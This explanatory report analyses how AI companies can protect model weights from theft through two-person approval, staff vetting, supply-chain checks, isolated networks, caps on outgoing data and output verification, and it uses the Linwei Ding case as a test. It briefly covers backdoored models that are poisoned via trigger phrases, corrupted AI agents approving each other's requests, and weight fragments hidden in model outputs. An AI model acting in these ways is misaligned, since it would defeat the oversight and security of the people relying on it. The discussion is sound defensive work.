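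The table also assumes that any two people can approve a theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires at least one of the two to be a custodian, a member of the most heavily vetted group. With five custodians among 20 authorised people, this rule cuts the chance that a corrupt pair can approve a theft from 1.7 to about 0.8 per cent. With five among 500, it cuts the chance from 96 to about 5 per cent. The authorised group can therefore be large if one of the two approvers must come from a small group. But attackers then know whom to target, so the custodians' chance of giving in may be well above 1 per cent. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes physical protection and counter-espionage support for people who handle sensitive material, to make them harder to threaten or extort.

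The draft also repeats advice from the US standards agency NIST to consider rotating approvers, which reduces the risk of collusion. If a company picked a random pair from 20 people each week, two particular people would be paired about once every 190 weeks, or nearly four years. Rotation would hinder an opportunist more than a patient attacker, and it would fail if the requester could choose the approver.

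### The dispute over the low tens

RAND's experts disagreed in particular about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless companies cut the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. More generally, the most controversial measures were those at SL4 and SL5 that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

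The collusion figures support the first group if each person can read the weights. A hundred such people would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one thief, and a 26 per cent chance of including at least two. The figures matter less if most people can use only a narrow interface, because one dishonest user gains little. RAND similarly says that better interfaces can greatly ease the trade-off between security and productivity. The two sides may disagree partly about how far to trust the interfaces, since a single overlooked flaw in one could let any of its users steal the weights.

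RAND's caps look like a compromise. Only the cap of 20 people who can make copies is in the low tens, while 100 people can run their own code. The order of the caps makes sense given the arithmetic above, because they are strictest where one person could do the most damage. The exact numbers are harder to justify, since the arithmetic gives no reason to accept 50 people in the isolated room but not 60. A company that trusted its door searches less than RAND does might want far fewer.

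### Vetting and the five sensitivity levels

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes background checks on all employees, extensive screening every six months for anyone who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems, and staff training in reporting suspicious behaviour. In support of the training, RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. That is a reason to make reporting easy, although in most cases nobody noticed anything or nobody said so.

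At SL4, people with direct access to the weights go through a programme comparable to the one the US government uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. RAND also suggests occasional integrity tests. It claims that some kinds have deterred misconduct, but not that the tests reliably identify dishonest people.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bases vetting on five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, and assigns every job in the company a level according to its access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. These levels classify staff, unlike RAND's security levels, which classify systems. All staff fill in a "Private SF-86", which is modelled on the form for US security clearance applicants but checked against sources that a private company can lawfully use.

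| Level | Vetting | Obligations in the access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **SenL-1** (basic company access) | Disclosure form; fresh screening every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| **SenL-2** | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 |
| **SenL-3** | Disclosure form | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| **SenL-4** | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | Adds notice of travel and acceptance of dual authorisation |
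| **SenL-5** (custodians of the weights) | As for SenL-4; fresh screening every 13 months | Adds special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring also increases with the level, from periodic checks of criminal records and accounts to close observation of what custodians do on the most sensitive systems. Local law determines how much monitoring a company may do. When a warning sign appears, the company can suspend the person's access while it investigates.

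Surprisingly, the draft calls for a full rescreening of custodians every 13 months, whereas RAND recommends one every six months for people with access at SL3. More intensive monitoring may make up for the difference, but the draft doesn't show that it does.

The draft describes the five vetting levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leaves open whether they are sufficient against the most capable states. A company may need government help, for example through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. The draft gives the weakness of private vetting as a reason to use dual authorisation. This fits the arithmetic, because a company that can't do much to lower each person's chance of being corrupt has to rely more on small groups and second approvers.

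Government help would bring its own difficulties. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft, said that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that many of its technical staff are not US citizens. She also argued that the strict separation of information typical of government programmes would reduce productivity too much at AI companies. Nevo also lists personnel security among the problems a national programme would have to solve.

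Even government vetting misses some spies. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. She was recruited because she opposed US policy in Central America. Her case shows that a cleared employee's chance of being corrupt isn't zero, though it doesn't show how many spies the vetting stopped.

### A prosecuted theft at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is a useful test of these controls. According to prosecutors cited in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he joined Google in 2019 and began taking confidential information three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. The material concerned the chips, hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, but did not include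 model weights.

NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports the US Department of Justice's allegation that Ding uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, and downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google. Prosecutors also said that he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting a company he had founded.

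In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him.

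Ding had ample insider access and was patient for about a year. Based on what the court accepted, he was a dishonest employee rather than a state agent, so SL3 should stop an attacker like him.

Narrow interfaces would have helped little, because an engineer can use a model without reading its weights but can't use a chip design without reading it. A limit on outgoing data designed for terabytes might not have stopped him either, since the roughly 2,000 pages that prosecutors presented at the trial would be a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. He would have had more trouble taking model weights, because a program can read them for him and a very large transfer is easier to spot.

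Dual authorisation would probably have made the largest difference. If sending confidential files outside the company had required a colleague's approval, Ding would have repeatedly needed an accomplice or a careless approver over the course of a year. Few companies could apply that rule to every document, but copying the weights is rare enough to make the rule practical there.

Whether vetting could have caught Ding would have depended on its timing. A background check in 2019 could not have found an approach that came three years later. The uploads lasted just under 12 months, so screening every 13 months, as in the SL5 draft, could have missed them, while RAND's screening every six months would have taken place at least once during that period. The draft's rules on foreign contacts, second jobs and travel would all have applied. But Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports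 that, according to prosecutors, Ding did not tell Google about his ties to either of the two Chinese companies. A duty to report gives an employer grounds to dismiss someone who breaks it, but does not uncover the breach.

Because of the borrowed badge, a badge reader would have recorded Ding as present when he was abroad. If a company relied on badges alone to enforce a two-person rule, one person could satisfy it by carrying two badges. The SL5 draft tries to prevent this by requiring more than one proof of identity at the door.

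Ding's sentence may also weaken deterrence. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes making staff aware of the severe consequences of a breach. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, but Ding received less than one year in total, and the judge said even this exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. Someone who expected millions for a leading model's weights might risk a similar sentence, although a court could well punish the theft of weights more harshly.

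### What these controls miss

Attackers can use software exploits to avoid the approval step, as in the worked example, but the approval system itself can also have flaws. It is an attractive target because breaking it defeats the two-person rule for every request at once.

The administrators who run the approval software, create its accounts and reset lost logins are a less obvious gap. Suppose that ten administrators, in addition to the 20 people with access, could each override the rule alone. The chance that at least one of the ten is corrupt is about 10 per cent. This raises the total risk from 1.7 to about 11 per cent, and the company would lose most of the benefit of dual authorisation. Administrators therefore belong in the count of people with access, and changes to the approval system also need a second person's approval. RAND's SL4 controls also send the logs to a separate network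 over a one-way connection, so that an administrator can't edit them afterwards.

Careless approvers weaken the two-person rule even if they are honest. If a corrupt employee has a one-in-three chance that a colleague will approve a request without reading it, the risk in a group of 20 is at least 6 per cent, over three times the risk from a corrupt pair. Carelessness may be worse in a small group, where the same few people see each other's requests every day and come to trust them. Fewer, clearer requests would help, as would test requests that reviewers should refuse. RAND already recommends that security teams check whether staff report staged attacks, and the same method would work for approvals.

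A count of who has privileged access should include AI agents as well as staff. Two copies of the same model should not approve each other's requests, because whatever corrupts one would probably corrupt the other.

A two-person rule also assumes that the second person is free to refuse. If both approvers report to the same manager, the manager may be able to instruct them both. RAND's SL4 benchmark addresses the risk of a dishonest senior official by including instructions for staff on how to report suspected illegitimate access outside the company, for example to the FBI. Outside reporting helps when an order is improper, but not when it is lawful and binds the whole company. In that case both approvers would have to comply and the custodians would have to supply their parts of the key, so the weights would leave the company even though every check worked as designed.

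## Supply-chain vetting against patient attackers

Getting a component with a hidden function into an AI company usually takes patience. Two-person rules don't stop such a component once it is installed, so the main defence is to vet whatever comes in from outside, including software, hardware, data and people.

### What patience buys

A patient attacker can earn trust. The person who planted the backdoor (a hidden way in) in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, earned it by contributing useful work for more than two years. Such an attacker can also enter through a supplier. RAND's three supply-chain vectors are the services and equipment a company uses, the outside code it builds into its own, and the vendors that hold its information. At SL3, RAND expects the company to secure the whole chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners".

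A patient attacker can also place an employee who works honestly for years before stealing anything, or wait for a defence to lapse, for example when a busy security team postpones a supplier's review or an administrator turns off a protection for an afternoon.

Patience also helps attackers after they break in. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats (well-resourced attackers who settle into a network) go undiscovered for years. RAND also cites press reports that US spy agencies planned in 2011 to place millions of physical and digital implants. An agency placing that many presumably doesn't know in advance which ones it will need.

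AI companies are exposed to this kind of advance work. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to enable them to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Many of the chips, buildings and staff will already be in place by then. An attacker who got in during 2026 could still have access when the stricter controls begin, and checking only new deliveries would not detect them.

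### Why one check is not enough

Suppose an AI company thoroughly reviews the volunteer's free program before adopting it. Even a more careful review would find nothing, because the program is still harmless. The malicious lines arrive two years later in a routine update. Hiring checks similarly fail to catch a graduate with a clean record who plans to do nothing wrong until he has access to the weights.

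Repeating the check helps more if the attacker can't predict when it will happen. If the company reviews a supplier every January, an attacker who knows this can act in February and has eleven months to clean up. If checks instead come at random, on average λ times a year, and the attack stays visible for a fraction *w* of a year, it escapes every check with probability e^(−λ*w*). An attack that is visible for one month escapes 92 per cent of the time if checks come once a year on average, 37 per cent if they come monthly, and about 1 per cent if they come weekly.

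These figures are based on the assumption that a check always recognises an attack in progress. A check's ability to do so depends on whether it examines the supplier, the artefact (the program or device the supplier delivers) or the artefact's behaviour. The entries below are judgements about seven common controls.

| Control | What it tests | What a patient attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
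| Supplier inventory and repeated assessment | Supplier | Run an honest business until the product is in place, or corrupt one employee of an honest supplier |
| Build provenance | Artefact: where it came from | Put the malicious code in the official source |
| Reproducible builds | Artefact: whether it matches its source | The same, or tamper with a tool that every builder uses |
| Signed code on an allow-list | Artefact, plus its behaviour during testing | Write code that behaves well until a later date or signal |
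| Chip tests and inspection | Artefact, plus some of its behaviour | Alter the design, so that every chip looks the same |
| Two encryptors from different makers | Nothing: it limits the harm one bad maker can do | Spend years getting into both makers |
| Custom development | Nothing: it removes the supplier | Join the team that writes the replacement |

### Supplier records and repeated assessment

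The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for a company to list its direct suppliers, recording what each provides, which projects use it and how critical it is. The company continuously assesses all its suppliers against the same criteria, including security, quality and trustworthiness. Contracts must pass the security requirements down to subcontractors, and the company must also investigate its suppliers' own suppliers, several tiers back.

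RAND's SL1 benchmark includes a review of a program's reputation before the company adopts it. SL2 adds a review of suppliers' security, and SL3 adds an inventory of software and requires the supply chain's security to match the company's own. A patient attacker is best prepared for the SL1 check, because he has spent his time building a good reputation.

Repeated assessment can detect changes at a supplier, such as its purchase by a foreign investor or the departure of its security team, but it is unlikely to detect one dishonest engineer at an otherwise unchanged firm. An inventory of components helps once somebody has discovered that one is poisoned, because the company can quickly find every machine that uses it.

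A shorter list of suppliers is also safer. Suppose each supplier independently has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of being compromised. With 200 suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised within a year is 63 per cent. With 50 suppliers it is 22 per cent, but it rises to 71 per cent over five years. Cutting the list works better against an attacker who must act quickly than against one who can wait. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, code that touches the weights should likewise include as little outside code as possible.

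### Build provenance

A build platform turns source code into a program that a machine can run. An attacker who tampers with the build can add malicious code that doesn't appear in the source. Build provenance is a record of how a program was built, including the build platform and source code used.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts is a set of industry guidelines for producing and checking such records. The current version, 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, has one track for builds and a new one for source code. The build track has three levels:

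- **Level 1**: the producer supplies a record that identifies the program by a digital fingerprint. Anyone could fake the record.
- **Level 2**: a hosted build platform generates the record and signs it.
- **Level 3**: the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the code that runs during a build.

The customer, or a package registry acting for the customer, then compares the record with what it expects. If the program should come from the main branch of a particular project, the customer rejects a copy built from anywhere else.

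SLSA gives the attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example of the problem. An intruder installed an implant in the build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build. SLSA's higher build levels make such an implant harder to install and its results harder to disguise. In the event-stream case, an attacker who controlled a small component published a malicious version without changing its source code. A provenance check would have exposed the mismatch between the published version and the source.

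The source track covers the step before the build. Level 2 requires a reliable history of changes, Level 3 requires the project to enforce its rules continuously, and Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change. Level 3 addresses an attacker who waits for a lapse in enforcement. If an administrator switches off a rule, adds code and switches the rule back on, the project's record of continuous enforcement restarts from a later change.

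None of this addresses a producer who turns malicious. The volunteer could follow every rule of the build track, and the record would correctly show that the malicious release came from his official source code. SLSA states that its controls can't directly mitigate this, and that consumers need another basis for trust, such as an active community of users or a company with a reputation to lose. The two-person rule at Source Level 4 would force the volunteer to find an accomplice, fool a reviewer or find one who approves changes without reading them. SLSA lists all three as threats it does not currently address. With enough time he could also build a second identity and approve his own work, so the project has to make sure no one controls two reviewers' accounts.

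The levels also don't cover a program's dependencies, the other programs built into it. A program at the highest level may contain a component with no provenance, and a patient attacker can choose to attack that component. Two more tracks are in development. The working draft of SLSA's *What's new* describes the Dependency Track as a way for producers to measure and reduce the risk from third-party components, and the Build Environment Track as a way to check the build platform's own parts.

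One of the guidelines' principles is to trust a few well-defended platforms and automatically check everything they produce. This saves a lot of work, because a company can't investigate thousands of individual developers. But it also makes each platform a more valuable target, and an attacker with several years may prefer to attack one difficult platform that everybody uses rather than many easy targets.

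### Reproducible builds and allow-lists

Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust a single build platform. Developers set up the build so that the same source code always produces exactly the same file, and several independent parties build the program and compare the results. An attacker who has spent two years getting into one platform would gain little, because a file tampered with there would not match the others.

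SLSA gives the Go programming language as an example. People trust the service that distributes Go packages because anyone can rebuild them, and a public database of fingerprints ensures that all users receive the same file. That makes it harder to send a poisoned copy only to an AI company. However, rebuilding doesn't reveal malicious source code, and if everyone uses the same tampered build tool, their results will match even though they are compromised.

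The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires machines that read the weights to stay on isolated networks and run only code on an allow-list. Engineers can't write and run code interactively there. They must test and sign it first, and the AI chips check the signature before running it. The draft also warns of composition attacks, in which an attacker combines several approved operations, each harmless alone, to get data out.

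A signature shows that somebody approved the code and that nobody has altered it since, but the approval is only as reliable as the testing behind it. Malicious code set to activate on a particular date appears harmless in every test before then. The company also has to review its list of approved programs, because one that engineers approved four years ago may remain there out of habit. The draft lets each company decide how often to do this.

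### Chips, encryptors and custom components

An attacker who alters an AI chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all other security mechanisms, according to the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft requires companies to test a sample of their chips before accepting them, to confirm that the rest of the computer can't read protected memory, that the chips can prove their identity, and that they reject unsigned firmware (the low-level software that controls them). Companies must also inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-ray-type imaging, material analysis and electrical tests. Chips on isolated networks also need protection that detects tampering and may erase sensitive data in response.

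The value of inspecting a random sample of chips depends on how many the attacker has altered. Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips, an attacker has altered ten, and the company inspects 200 at random. The chance that the sample includes an altered chip is about 18 per cent. If the attacker has altered 1,000 chips, the sample will almost certainly include one. Sampling is still useful when it is likely to miss a few altered chips, because large models run across many chips and an attacker who alters only a few may capture only parts of the weights.

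Sampling helps less if the attacker has spent years inside the chip designer and altered the design itself. Every chip then contains the backdoor, and inspectors have no clean chip to compare it with. The chips would also pass tests of their security features, because a backdoor that responds only to a secret signal leaves those features working normally. The firmware rule has a similar limit, because the chips accept whatever the manufacturer signs. RAND's SL4 benchmark goes further by requiring source-code audits of all hardware used on devices, but a company would need its suppliers' cooperation to do them.

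Chip designers need years of notice to add security features, so the draft tells companies to request them while the chips are still being designed. Defenders therefore need patience too, because a company that waits until it faces a serious threat won't be able to buy chips with those features if nobody has designed them.

For connections between sites, the draft requires at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers. The second encrypts the output of the first, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance per year of compromising each manufacturer, independently. Over one year, the chance that it compromises both is 0.25 per cent, so the second device reduces the risk by a factor of 20. Over five years, the chance is 23 per cent for a given manufacturer and about 5 per cent for both, a reduction by a factor of about four.

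The calculation also assumes that the manufacturers share nothing. If both devices contain the same chip or the same piece of code, one compromise may defeat both, and a company would have to look inside the devices to check for shared parts. The draft leaves open whether long-distance connections can be secure enough against the most capable states, even with several encryptors.

If no supplier is trustworthy enough, a company can develop a critical component itself, but it then becomes responsible for the component's quality. The draft asks the company to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that it can maintain the component. RAND warns organisations at SL1 against proprietary security products because they are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones. An in-house component may therefore stop a patient attacker who works through a supplier but add flaws that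 a skilled hacker can exploit, so it makes sense only for a company whose engineers can build it well.

### Training data and other outside content

AI companies also train on enormous amounts of text, images and code. An attacker could publish material containing a trigger and wait for a company to train on it. The trained model might then behave normally until it meets a particular phrase. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a profile from NIST, warn that training data may come from unknown, untrusted sources. They add that companies can track the source code that defines a model but can't fully track everything that goes into the final weights. Build provenance is therefore less complete for a model than for an ordinary program.

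RAND left training-data poisoning out of its 2024 list of 38 attack vectors because poisoning was less likely to be part of a weight theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* includes it, partly because AI models now do security work. A poisoned model that reviews code, for example, might approve a malicious update. The draft standard warns that an attacker could target a company's software and its training data together, so that each attack amplifies the other.

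Under the draft's rules, outside data first goes into a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automated detectors look for poisoned training data, attempts to override a model's safeguards, and inputs designed to make a model fail. Data that passes can move inside, and the rest goes into quarantine, where human reviewers examine all of it or a sample. The weak point is harmful data that the detectors miss, because the detailed rules do not send it to a person for review.

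The draft says that robust detection of such content remains an open research problem and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It requires companies to invest in research but says it is uncertain whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. An attacker with time can also test material against publicly available detectors until it passes.

One requirement does address patient attackers. Companies must record which detector version screened each piece of data, so that they can rescan it when detection improves substantially. A scan in 2028 could then catch poisoned data that passed in 2026. Removing the data's effects from a model already trained on it would be much harder than deleting the file.

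### Fast updates and poisoned updates

RAND asks for more frequent software updates at each of the first three security levels. Once a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed the fix. Quick updates therefore defend against skilled attackers and many less skilled ones. But updates are also how the volunteer delivers his malicious code, so a company that installs every release immediately may be among the first to run a poisoned one.

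Waiting some days after a new release becomes public before installing it gives others time to notice malicious code, but it also delays security fixes. Let *q* be the chance that a release contains malicious code, *m* the average number of days before somebody discovers it, and *h* the daily chance that attackers exploit the flaw that the release fixes. If a company waits *d* days, its total risk is roughly *q*e^(−*d*/*m*) + *hd*. This risk is lowest when the company waits *m* ln(*q*/(*mh*)) days, or zero days if *q*/*m* is no greater than *h*.

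The table applies this formula to three cases. The numbers are invented, and *q* is 0.1 per cent throughout.

| Case | Days to discovery (*m*) | Daily risk from the old flaw (*h*) | Risk if installed at once | Risk after eight days | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine release, hasty attacker | 2 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.01% | About 8 days |
| Urgent fix, hasty attacker | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 4% | None |
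| Routine release, patient attacker | 180 | 0.001% | 0.1% | Slightly over 0.1% | None |

Waiting eight days to install a routine release cuts the risk by a factor of ten if the attacker is hasty, for example because he has stolen a developer's password and must use it before she notices. The wait does almost nothing against a patient attacker who has hidden his code well enough to survive for months, even though it looks like a defence against him. Waiting greatly increases the risk when the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

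The formula also depends on other people examining new releases during the wait. If every customer waited eight days and nobody examined the releases, the search for malicious code would only begin eight days later. Other users would also find little if the code activated only on an AI company's machines. And an attacker could label a poisoned release as an urgent security fix, which would tempt companies to skip the wait.

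A company can use the waiting time better by reading the changed lines, rebuilding the program and running it on an isolated test system. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* supports this approach by adopting a NIST rule that a company should assess a component before every update. But SLSA allows an organisation to exempt trusted robots from two-person review, such as Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies. SLSA's list of threats, however, recommends two human reviewers even for a robot's changes. For code that can reach the weights, the stricter advice seems right, since an exempt robot would let in a poisoned update without review.

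It also makes sense to vary review time by machine. Servers that face the internet need urgent fixes at once, because anybody can attack them. Machines on an isolated network are harder to reach, which lowers *h* and allows a longer review. A poisoned update would also do the most damage on these machines. Using less outside software helps in both places, because there are fewer flaws to fix and fewer updates to trust.

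### Placing an employee

A recruit placed in an AI company is more likely to reach a job with access to the weights the longer they stay. Suppose an intelligence service supports 20 graduates, each with a 15 per cent chance of joining a particular company, and 5 per cent of the company's staff can reach the weights. If the company assigns jobs at random, the chance that at least one recruit gets a job with access is about 14 per cent. If the recruits have several years to seek transfers, and 30 per cent of those hired get access, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. Keeping the number of people with access small helps, but recruits with enough time can still transfer into those jobs.

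The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires a new screening whenever someone moves to a more sensitive role, so an employee placed by an attacker is checked again when they get closer to the weights. It also requires compensating controls for people who get provisional access before their vetting is complete, since a placed employee could otherwise act while the company was still checking them.

Periodic screening is less effective than it looks because the questions are much the same each time. If each screening had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a recruit, 33 per cent of recruits would pass five screenings. But if half the recruits were so well prepared that screening never exposed them, and the other half faced a 40 per cent chance each time, 54 per cent would pass all five, even though the first screening would still expose 20 per cent on average. Further screenings could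 never bring the share who pass below 50 per cent. Varying the methods would help more than repeating them, for example by adding checks on what employees do with their access.

A recruit could also join a supplier with weaker vetting. The draft therefore applies its sensitivity levels to the staff of outside developers, but this is hardly possible for open-source projects, which anyone can join under any name.

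When an employee planted by an attacker tries to copy the weights, his years of good behaviour matter mainly because they may have made him an approver or made his colleagues less careful with his requests.

### Whether vetting answers patience

Vetting addresses only part of the threat from patient attackers. It makes a false reputation harder to build and may deter an attacker who can't keep one up. But if an attacker can behave well for as long as the checks last, more thorough vetting mostly makes him wait longer, which is the burden he is best able to bear. A better test of a control is whether it keeps an attacker who has waited two years as far from the weights as one who arrived last week.

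If every permission ends after 30 days unless someone renews it, a stolen login or forgotten account can't stay useful for years. Changing encryption keys regularly also limits how long a stolen key is useful. Neither measure does much about an employee placed by an attacker if his manager renews his access every month because he is good at his job.

Rebuilding servers from a trusted copy removes implants that an attacker has since added to their software. Suppose a company rebuilds its servers every 30 days, and the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of being caught each time he breaks back in. Over three years he would have to break in about 36 times, and his chance of never being caught would fall to about 16 per cent. An implant in the trusted copy or in the chips, however, survives each rebuild. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes frequent checks of systems against a known good configuration,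 which would detect many changes but would not show whether the original had been tampered with.

Repeated checks can also use knowledge that wasn't available at first. Software, chips and data may pass for years and then fail once researchers learn what to look for, so it is worth keeping samples and records even when nothing seems wrong. An attacker then has to evade later detection methods that he can't test against.

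Regularly replacing suppliers gives an established attacker less time but gives new attackers more chances to enter, and a replacement may be less secure than the firm it displaces. Rotating staff through sensitive jobs would be worse, because it enlarges the group of people who have had access. Keys, permissions and machine images are better candidates for rotation, because replacing them doesn't require trusting someone new.

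Waiting also has drawbacks for the attacker, because recruits change their minds, companies replace components, and old weights lose value as better models appear. A placed employee or dormant implant is therefore most useful against future models, which gives defenders a reason to check existing systems again before each major training run. Some patient attackers will still get past all of these checks, and one who copies the weights slowly may draw little attention.

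## Limits on loss that apply to every attacker

An attacker who gets past every check still has to move terabytes of data out of the building. A company can make this theft slow or useless without knowing who the attacker is. It can disconnect the machines that hold the weights from outside networks, limit how much data can leave them, or keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chips that use them.

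### Isolated networks

RAND's SL5 benchmark requires the weights to stay on an isolated network, with no connection to the internet or the company's ordinary systems, unless the model is serving users. Data should rarely leave this network, and only with approval from several people and on encrypted storage devices that can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. The total leaving by any route can't exceed 50 GB a month.

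The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* places one isolated network inside another. Staff and less capable models do research on the outer network. Only machines in the inner zones, called Weight Enclaves, load the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network may directly connect two enclaves, so a company has to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. As a speculative workaround, it suggests that the sites exchange training updates by disk once a day.

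Isolation is hard to maintain. Some classified networks continually test whether they can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred on them about 300 times a year. The figure doesn't include how long the connections lasted. RAND also cites a security company's count of 17 malware families that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. An attacker can also disrupt an important service and hope that staff connect an outside device to repair it. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore forbids breaking the isolation even when the system is down.

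The damage an accidental connection can do depends on its speed. Suppose an isolated network has 300 accidental connections a year, each lasting a minute. At 1 GB per second, 18 TB could leave in a year, which is more than the size of a large model. At 100 KB per second, only 1.8 GB could leave. A cap on outgoing data therefore limits the damage when isolation fails, as long as the accidental connection doesn't bypass it.

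### Caps on outgoing data

The time needed to copy the weights over a network is their size divided by the connection speed. The table's 10 TB model and first two speeds are illustrative, and the other three speeds are RAND's caps. The last two columns show what happens if the thief can shrink the copy.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full 10 TB | Copy 10 times smaller | Copy 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
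| 1 MB per second | 116 days | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 KB per second | 3.2 years | 116 days | 12 days |
| 50 GB a month (SL5) | 17 years | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5 per cent of the weights a year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years | 73 days |
| 1 per cent of the weights a year (SL3) | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |

The SL3 cap covers only servers on which researchers can run their own code, so it is less strict than it looks. The SL4 cap applies to the total across all continuous connections between the protected machines and the outside world. The SL5 cap is a fixed amount, so it would let out 60 per cent of a 1 TB model each year, twelve times as much as the SL4 cap. RAND presumably relies more on the approval of each transfer at SL5.

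At SL4 the cap also has to be in hardware, for example a cable that can't carry data faster than the cap. An attacker who has taken over the servers can change a limit set in software but can't speed up the cable, so a skilled attacker would need as long as an amateur to send the same file through it. Skill still matters if it helps the attacker make the file smaller or find an exit that the cap doesn't cover.

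The attacker's patience matters much more. A criminal group that must finish within a few months could not copy the full model at 100 KB per second, but an intelligence service might be willing to wait three years. Whether the copy is still worth having depends on how quickly the model becomes outdated. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a thief who had spent 3.2 years copying could train an equally good model with about 4 per cent of the original computing power. Under a faster cap that allowed a full copy in 116 days, the figure would be about 72 per cent. Although the faster cap would only delay the theft, the cap of 100 KB per second therefore removes most of the commercial reason for it.

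A model's danger may not fall as quickly as its price. If a model could help someone build a weapon in 2026, a copy completed in 2029 could still do so. Better models might be widely available by then, but their developers might have restricted them more carefully.

Slower copying also gives the company more time to notice the theft. If monitoring has a 1 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs 116 days escapes detection 31 per cent of the time, while one who needs 3.2 years escapes about once in 100,000 attempts. But if the slower thief shrinks the copy a hundredfold, he needs only 12 days and escapes 89 per cent of the time. Assuming a constant daily chance may also overstate the odds of detection, since slow copying may come to look normal.

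### How small a stolen copy can be

The caps depend on an estimate of how far a thief can shrink the weights. In 2024, RAND recommended allowing for at least a tenfold reduction, partly because a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which could cut the copying time from months to days. Thieves can compress weights more than ordinary users can because they can accept a copy that needs repair before it runs efficiently. The evidence is strongest for the factor of 16, which the researchers tested on a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), a very small model by current standards. The evidence for higher factors is less direct,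 but they also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, so a cautious company would set its cap using the 100-fold column of the table.

### When too much has to leave

A strict cap is practical only if the useful output is much smaller than the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* states this assumption and says that "alternative controls are required" where it doesn't hold, but doesn't specify them.

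The SL4 cap would allow about 1.4 GB a day to leave the machines that hold a 10 TB model. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 340 million tokens a day, or 170,000 for each of 2,000 employees. An employee who runs several AI agents at once could need more. The draft suggests ways to stay under a cap. A company can move systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send out summaries instead of full results. The most capable model could also write only the plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave would then carry out the experiment.

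None of this would be enough for a popular public service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of a 1 TB model whose service sends out 1 TB of data a day. A cap low enough to protect the weights would shut down the service.

This may explain part of a dispute among RAND's experts. Some considered rate limits extremely useful and thought they would barely hinder legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate work. The first view is plausible for an isolated research system, and the second for a busy public service. The disagreement about effectiveness probably also depends on compression, where the 2026 results support the sceptics. RAND warned that limits might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous.

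### Checking what the model sends out

If a company can't restrict the amount of data, it can check that the data is what the model should have produced. An attacker who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking answers by repeating the model's calculation. Language models choose words partly at random, but the software generates this randomness from a starting number, so anyone with the same model, question and starting number can get almost the same answer.

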